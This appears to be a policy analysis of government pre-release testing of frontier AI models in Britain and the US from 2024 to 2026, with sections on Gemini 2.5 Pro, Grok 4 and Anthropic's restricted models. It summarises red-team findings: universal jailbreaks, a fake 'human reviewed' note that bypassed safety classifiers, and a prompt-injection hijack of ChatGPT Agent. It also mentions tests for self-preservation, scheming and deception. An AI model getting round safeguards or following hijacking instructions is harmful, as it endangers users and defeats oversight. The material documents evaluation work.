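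On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted feedback from a limited release and would publish a model card when the model went into production. But Google had already opened the model to all its free users, as TIME reported, and had written on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

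On 16 April Google published a model card, which was eight pages long by TIME's count and six by Fortune's. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, Google added a 17-page document. In it Google reported that the model had improved significantly, though not yet dangerously, in areas such as hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

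On 29 August a cross-party group of about 60 British parliamentarians sent an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, which PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) reproduces. They alleged that the release lacked the transparency Google had promised in paragraph VIII and called this "a troubling breach of trust". They argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever its label. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each model which government agencies and third parties had tested it and exactly when.

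Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception" (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, although a reader of the statement could easily conclude that the institute had tested it before launch. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

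The parliamentarians' case is strongest on disclosure. Google took five months to explain whether the British government had been involved, and did so only after repeated questions from the press. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, but that is a thin defence, since an explanation is much less useful to the public months after a model's release. Their case on testing is weaker, because Google said it had assessed the model before release and the Seoul commitments call for outside evaluation only "as appropriate". Sharing the model with the institute after launch did fall short of the agreement Sunak had described at Bletchley, but Google had never signed a text containing it.

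The argument about the word "experimental" also affects which tests count as pre-deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists Google's outside testers under testing before deployment. Yet the fullest access any of them had was to a preview version labelled 05-06, which came out about six weeks after the public first got the model. Their testing came before deployment if that means the final production release, but after it by the parliamentarians' definition.

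The parliamentarians could appeal only to voluntary promises. Kyle, the technology secretary, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But according to TIME, reports emerged in February 2025 that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought closer alignment with the Trump administration.

### The record to May 2026

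Google DeepMind and the UK government agreed a *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* in December 2025. Under it, the company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not mention access before release. Priority access could therefore mean a copy weeks before launch or a better connection to a model already on sale.

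In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, a Google DeepMind announcement, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models", but they gave no dates for any test. Google had by then become quicker to publish its documents. The newsletter thezvi noted that the model card and safety results for Gemini 3 came out with the model, but found it disappointing how little was known about the outside testing.

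Anthropic and OpenAI have clearer records of British tests before release. The institute received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch, and examined it for signs of misaligned behaviour, such as attempts at self-preservation or awareness that it was being tested. The institute also studied the cyber, biological and chemical capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 and tried to break its safeguards. OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions as well as candidates for the final release. Some testers received a version without safety training or filters, although the Future of Life Institute does not state which testers. The longest continuous access for any tester was two to three weeks.

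Those tests were still late by another measure, because OpenAI's outside testers finished after the company had widely deployed GPT-5 internally. OpenAI also had the final say over which of their findings appeared in its system card. Even so, the Future of Life Institute singled out the company's external testing as strong in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

By May 2026 the British institute had also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had made available only to selected organisations, and had signed an agreement with Microsoft.

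| Developer | British testing on public record to May 2026 | Was it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview and others | Yes for Sonnet 4.5; Mythos Preview had no general release |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and others | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Several Gemini models | Yes for at least one early model, according to 2024 reports; no for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Microsoft | An agreement with the institute | The agreement alone does not show a test |
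| xAI | None for Grok 4; xAI did not name its outside testers | Unknown |
| Z.ai | None for GLM-4.6; a Chinese state academy tested for the company | No record |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None for Llama 4, R1 or Qwen3-Max | No record |

The last three rows rely on the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, which covers one leading model per company and draws partly on the companies' own survey answers. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests and that some evaluators had access for more than five weeks. Britain's institute may have been among those evaluators. The comparison lists external testing only as "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

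None of these entries shows that a developer refused access. Showing that would require evidence that the institute asked for a model and the developer said no. The institute may have tested some of these models privately. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports more than 30 models evaluated since November 2023, with the results shared mainly inside government and with the companies.

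### Why access came late or not at all

Google seems to have supplied Gemini 2.5 Pro only after launch more out of haste than to avoid the institute. It had supplied earlier models, and a company trying to keep bad results from the British government would have had little reason to supply those or this one. Google's message on X about getting the model to people "asap" also fits that explanation.

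It is hard, though, to separate Google's haste from confidence in its model. Google had already run its own tests, and a developer that expected the institute to find something alarming would have had more reason to delay. Waiting also seems less worthwhile to a company that expects to learn nothing from it. The institute's later findings might show whether Google was overconfident, but they are not public.

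The 2024 reports fit somewhat better with a reluctance to answer to several governments. The three developers that had reportedly not shared their models were all based in the United States, while the one that had shared was run from London. The joint tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came only after both companies had signed agreements with the American institute. They may have wanted to settle terms with their own government first, which the wording at both summits would have encouraged. But the British institute was less than six months old in April 2024 and still hiring, so ordinary delay would have produced much the same sequence.

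Z.ai's choice of tester also fits a preference among developers for testing by their own governments. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked on general safety evaluations with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a Chinese ministry. Whether Britain asked to test GLM-4.6 is unknown. Both the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which suggests that a large developer can manage testing by a second government.

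The two best-known gaps in access concern Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each arguably the most capable public model when it came out. They are weak evidence that the strongest models are more likely to go untested, which would be the adverse selection that matters most. Journalists and campaigners mainly ask about the strongest models, so an untested minor release would probably go unnoticed. Campaigners also choose their targets for other reasons. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because of its proximity, and that he was concerned about apparent violations elsewhere too.

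The parliamentarians' request for exact testing dates would partly correct this bias if every developer met it for every release. The dates would show which models the institute received late, including those nobody had thought to ask about. To identify refusals, the institute would also have to publish the requests that developers turned down.

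## The five developers that signed in the United States, 2024 to May 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. The institute announced no others until May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed. If overconfidence keeps developers out of testing, the late signers should have been less worried about their own models than the early signers were, with less justification for their confidence. Public documents allow only a rough check, because nobody has published the developers' private risk estimates.

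### The agreements of August 2024

NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic would let the institute "receive access to major new models" before and after their release. The memoranda also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST did not define "major", so a company could treat an update as too small to submit. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

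Anthropic had already begun outside testing by then. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*, it gave the British institute the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with the Americans. Anthropic therefore did not wait to settle terms with its own government before dealing with Britain, although OpenAI may have. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, guessed that the British testers had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The guess rests on Anthropic's silence, but companies do have good reason to advertise generous access.

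Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the agreements came during a growing push to regulate potentially catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial California bill. A company would sign a testing agreement if it was worried about its models, or if it wanted to show lawmakers that voluntary arrangements were enough.

### The joint tests of late 2024

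The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes gave each developer its findings before release. They published the Sonnet results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after.

The evaluators first ran their tests on a small set of practice tasks and checked the results for problems that made the model look weaker than it was. They fixed those problems before running the full set. In many of the tests, the model controlled a virtual computer. The evaluators' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far, then carried out each action the model proposed and sent back the result. For cybersecurity, the American institute used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. It gave o1 ten attempts at each, with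 up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give these scores, each beside the score of the best model that the institutes used for comparison:

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
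|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are small. Sonnet's 2.5-point deficit on the American cyber test amounts to a single challenge. The apprentice-level score for o1 is also in doubt, because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put it at 46 per cent in their technical report, level with the best comparison model, while NIST's summary gives 36 per cent.

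In biology, the American institute found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most types of research question. When the evaluators gave it software for handling DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences. The British institute published none of its biology findings for either model.

The most worrying results concerned Sonnet's safeguards. The American institute tried public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The British institute's testers could also routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness. Anthropic released the model. The institutes had not asked for changes, and neither reported any that Anthropic made in response to the results. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not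 to treat the results as an indication of whether any system was safe or appropriate for release.

The o1 test shows another limit of testing before release, which is that evaluators who receive an unfinished model may underestimate the one the public gets. OpenAI supplied an early version that lacked some of the planned safeguards and had trouble using software tools. The evaluators built workarounds and concluded that o1 performed largely on a par with existing models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges no other model had. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, ranks o1 first of the 86 models it tracked at the time of release on its page *o1*. Both findings can be right, because Epoch's index covers subjects the institutes did not test, such as mathematics. But the faulty version probably contributed to the low British score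 for software engineering.

In its o1 system card, OpenAI mentioned that the institutes had tested a version of the model but left out what they found.

### How long the evaluators had

The institutes described their access to both models only as a "limited period". They acknowledged that with more time, users would probably get more out of the models and, in Sonnet's case, bypass the safeguards more thoroughly.

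Some later system cards state how many days testers had. miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and checked only some of them, so they may contain errors. CAISI had one week each to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The British institute had eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. By comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks.

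These short windows matter to the argument about who takes part, because a test that misses too much can leave more risk, even if every developer takes it, than a better test that some skip. Nobody knows how many dangerous abilities a one-week test misses. Anthropic may be the most willing of the five to submit its models, but its British evaluators had less time to test each successive Opus model.

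### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed by September 2025

The best evidence that testing improves models comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. About two weeks later, NIST endorsed both in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and credited the improvements to CAISI's research with the British institute. But the companies wrote the accounts themselves and chose which findings to include.

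OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI's team found two security flaws that it at first thought attackers could not use. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks the agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on any website where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

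CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. The testing succeeded in finding flaws, though only after they had reached customers.

The British institute's work with OpenAI ran from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. Its testers tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards on biological weapons by finding "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by retraining some of its filters, changing how it enforced its policies and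 correcting settings that had let harmful material pass unnoticed. By the end, according to OpenAI, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and set off so many warnings while developing one that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker.

US CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some weaknesses were simple, and a tester could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. Others were harder to find, including a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured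 its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. The testers had access to models with every level of protection from none to full, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the filters' scores as they attacked.

These accounts support one premise of the unilateralist's curse, that developers make mistakes in judging their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ specialists in misuse and had tested their safeguards, but government testers still found holes that the companies had missed. No equivalent record exists for the companies that had not yet signed, so the accounts cannot show whether those companies made bigger mistakes.

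### The agreements of May 2026

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST said they cover testing before and after release, including in classified settings and often with safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic remained signatories under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

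NIST presented the 2024 agreements as research on AI safety. It presented the 2026 agreements as national security testing, and listed a clear government understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among their benefits. The 2026 announcement does not include the 2024 phrase about access to "major new models". The phrase may still be in the agreements, which NIST only summarised.

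NIST's count of "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on unreleased models, follows a sentence about testing both before and after release, so it is not limited to pre-deployment tests. The number of models tested may be lower, because CAISI may have evaluated one model several times. NIST did not name the models, but other documents identify some of them, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, GPT-5, several Claude Opus models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST also did not name the developers of the unreleased models or report whether any developer had turned down a request.

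This secrecy makes the American record harder to use than the British one. Until May 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements, so their models probably account for many of the 40 evaluations. But CAISI also tested open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, and it may have tested other companies' closed models without announcing it. A company's signing date is therefore only a rough guide to when CAISI began testing its models.

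Press reports overstated how complete the announcement was. Meta was still the last large American developer without an agreement, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that "every major U.S. frontier AI lab" now took part in voluntary evaluations before release.

### The late signers' earlier records

Google DeepMind signed late in the United States, but it had already let the British institute and others test its models. Private testers had access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, according to Google, as quoted by miclchen. The Future of Life Institute found that some outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had three to five weeks with the safety filters switched off, longer than any of OpenAI's testers had for GPT-5. Google paid these testers and let them choose their own methods, but its own staff rated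 the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Google showed no general reluctance to let outsiders test its models. Its main failings were lateness and poor disclosure, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Microsoft is harder to place because it was better known for selling and testing other companies' models than for building its own frontier models. Its AI Red Team was among GPT-5's outside testers, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's comparison does not cover Microsoft. By the time Microsoft signed with CAISI, it also had an agreement with the British institute. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft kept a dangerous model of its own from evaluators.

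xAI's record is the weakest of the three. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that it had still not published a system card. Futurism quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who called the launch without safety documentation "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek normally published such documents. Both critics worked for rivals, but xAI had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing its models.

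xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is the earliest card the company now offers for the model. It was last updated on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and its results make the delay look more serious. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 scored 60 per cent through xAI's interface for developers and 71 per cent in its consumer version, while human experts score 22 per cent. On a test of finding errors in biology lab procedures, it scored 47 and 44 per cent against the experts' 38. xAI called biology its area of highest concern. It had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests, and it rated the overall risk of misuse as low.

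xAI has never announced a government biosecurity evaluation of Grok 4, though one would have been useful. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that unnamed outside testers had a version without safety training or filters, and that they finished all their tests before the model was widely used inside the company. If so, xAI handled the timing better than OpenAI did with GPT-5, but nobody can check the claim without knowing who the testers were.

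One comparison is weak evidence of overconfidence at xAI. In its August card, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent of the harmful requests in its main refusal test, even when the testers used jailbreaks. Microsoft reported in *Grok 4*, an entry in the catalogue of models it sells through its Azure cloud service, that the model did worse on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than others it had evaluated and offered there. Overconfidence could explain why xAI's own test gave a more reassuring result than Microsoft's, but so could a difference in how they tested the model. xAI relied heavily on written instructions that it gave the model before each conversation, and Microsoft may have tested Grok 4 without them. Microsoft also didn't publish the scores, so Grok 4 may have done much worse than the other models or only slightly worse.

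xAI then became more regular about publishing. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, it reported testing that model before release, and in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, it reused the refusal test from Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared on 7 April 2026, four weeks before the company signed with CAISI. For that model, xAI gave outside evaluators an early version so that they could test its refusals and check it for deception and scheming. Once again it did not name them.

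Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 on some of the safety tests xAI ran. On AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out malicious multi-step tasks, the compliance rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent. On AgentDojo, which measures how often hidden instructions can hijack a model, successful attacks rose from 2 to 33 per cent. xAI did not print the old figures beside the new ones, and it may have changed how it ran the tests. It still judged that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models. Because xAI published the worse results, overconfidence explains that judgment better than concealment does, though neither is proven.

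### Whether the most worried or the most capable signed first

The first two signers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the most capable developers, but their lead over Google DeepMind was small. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best model of September 2024 scored 135, Anthropic's October model 133 and a Google DeepMind model from September 130. OpenAI's score rose by six points between September and December, twice the gap between Anthropic and Google. Capability could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, but not why Google waited another twenty months.

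The leading model also changed during those months, while the list of signatories stayed the same. Google claimed the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and xAI claimed it with Grok 4 that July, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Both companies were describing their own products, but neither model was plainly behind the frontier.

Stated worry about AI does not reliably predict which developers signed. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, yet his company signed late and launched Grok 4 without a safety report. These positions may be consistent, because a developer can believe that AI in general is extremely dangerous but that its own model is safe, and the belief about its own model is the one that matters for testing. xAI rated Grok 4 as low risk, but OpenAI and Anthropic also judged their models safe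 enough to release, and no developer has published an estimate that would allow a direct comparison. Anthropic has the strongest case for having been both worried and capable, since it submitted a model to the British institute before it had any agreement with the US government.

The events of spring 2026 explain the late signatures better than anything known about the three companies' models. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering executive action to check models before release. Tom's Hardware named Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, as the catalyst. Agreements like these take longer than a day to negotiate, so the reports cannot have prompted them, but the companies may well have already known what the White House was considering. MeriTalk also noted that large technology firms had recently made deals with the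 Pentagon, which gave some of them another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

Three signatures on the same day suggest a common cause, although CAISI may have held the news for a single announcement. If each company had joined after discovering something alarming in its own model, the signatures would probably have been spread over time. The 2024 signatures also came while lawmakers were considering binding rules. Two occasions are not many, but on both, developers signed voluntary agreements when compulsory ones looked more likely.

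The delay may also have had as much to do with the institute as with the developers. Axios reported that the institute went through significant changes at the start of Trump's second term and that people expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. Its leadership was still unsettled in spring 2026, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic. With this much upheaval, the institute might not have been asking Google or xAI to sign.

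In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI anyway, which suggests that political hostility alone is not enough to drive a developer out of voluntary testing. The company may have valued the testing, or it may have concluded that withdrawing during a dispute about its trustworthiness would look bad.

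## Anthropic's restricted models and the voluntary review order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two new models from Anthropic, one of the first developers to sign a testing agreement. This came a little over five weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Two weeks after the restriction, OpenAI held back most of a launch at the government's request. Both events came soon after an executive order that made government review expressly voluntary, and they gave every developer a rough idea of what the consequences of cooperating or not cooperating might be.

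### What the order set up

The order grew out of alarm over the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days.

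The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

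The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Several news outlets described it as a review before public release, which may be weeks later. A developer that used the whole period would give evaluators at least 20 weekdays, about four times what CAISI had for recent Claude Opus models. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum and does not cover internal deployment.

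The order also relies on developers to approach the government about unreleased models, because the NSA's director can designate a model only if the government knows enough about it to run the benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. A cautious developer would ask, but one that wrongly thought its model was unremarkable would see no reason to. The overconfidence that leads a developer to skip testing could therefore also keep its model from being designated.

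The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or reviews were too short to find the risks.

Under a further clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. But the clause limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. The government could still use its existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one.

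### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend computer systems. The government had until 1 August to finish its framework, so Anthropic had no 30-day review to accept or refuse.

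According to Anthropic, government testers examined Fable 5 before release, but it is less clear whether CAISI was among them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, says that "the US government", UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says that CAISI researchers had tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It does not date those tests, and CAISI could have run them during the negotiations that followed the shutdown. CAISI probably did test Fable 5 before release, because it had done so with earlier Claude models under its agreement with Anthropic, but neither statement confirms this. Both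 statements also concern Fable 5's safeguards, not what the underlying model can do without them.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

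The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no unusual capability. When it ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could write it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

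Officials described the dispute differently. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one blamed the company's response to problems with the release. Another, quoted anonymously by Politico, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". These accounts don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, because the company could be right that the flaw was minor and still have handled the government's questions badly. Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor, but it published comparisons that others can check, while the officials were unnamed and gave no evidence.

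The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export either model, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in Enterprise AI World, quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" was odd because the review order, issued four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any power to license.

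Anthropic made concessions to reach that outcome. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised designated agencies earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Anthropic had asked on 12 June for a transparent legal process for the government to block unsafe releases, and it repeated on 30 June that strong regulation should apply equally to all frontier developers.

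The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* contrasted the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk with the Commerce Department's continued testing agreement with the company. The Commerce Department also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which ordered the shutdown. Prior testing did not protect Anthropic from that order. However, Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic's disclosures to CAISI prompted the order, so the episode should not be treated as a punishment for taking part in testing or for staying out.

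### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI came closer to being penalised for its openness with the government. On 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for some users, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reproduces the company's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it began with a "limited preview" at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

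It is uncertain how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, described the partners as vetted by the government in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) and attributed the limited launch to pressure from the administration. It also quoted OpenAI's objection to making such a process the "long-term default". Previewing a model's capabilities could mean anything from a briefing to full testing, so the case shows more about who controlled the timing than about what evaluators learned.

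No public account of the delay mentions a flaw in GPT-5.6. If the government held the model back because it was powerful rather than because it did badly in testing, any developer with a similarly powerful model could expect the same treatment, however good its safeguards.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, argued that the order had become an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion and called the controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every future frontier model. OpenAI may have agreed to the preview because of what had just happened to Anthropic. But it had let both governments test its models since 2024 and had business with the government to protect, so it might have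 agreed anyway.

On 21 July Google said that it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. There was apparently no comparable delay, which may be partly because Flash is Google's line of smaller models.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. An official had called the framework final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But on 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies met officials to review what Forlini (2026) called a "current draft" in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation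 framework*.

Sources told Axios that only the companies taking part would see the framework's details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The White House declined to comment, and nobody has given an official reason for the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark, which makes some sense because a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. The order neither classifies the rest of the framework, such as the terms of access and the protections for a developer's secrets, nor requires anyone to publish it. Forlini suggested that the administration might have security reasons or might not want outside researchers' views.

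The White House had still not released the framework on 13 October. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked that day in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain because UK AISI relies on American companies for most of the models it tests before release. Axios had asked the British government about the framework in August and received no answer.

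Keeping the review framework secret gives an advantage to developers that have read it, because they can plan launches around its rules. Other companies must either ask the government what the rules are or launch without knowing them, and a small company with a capable model may not know whom to ask. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left and right wanted the text published, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

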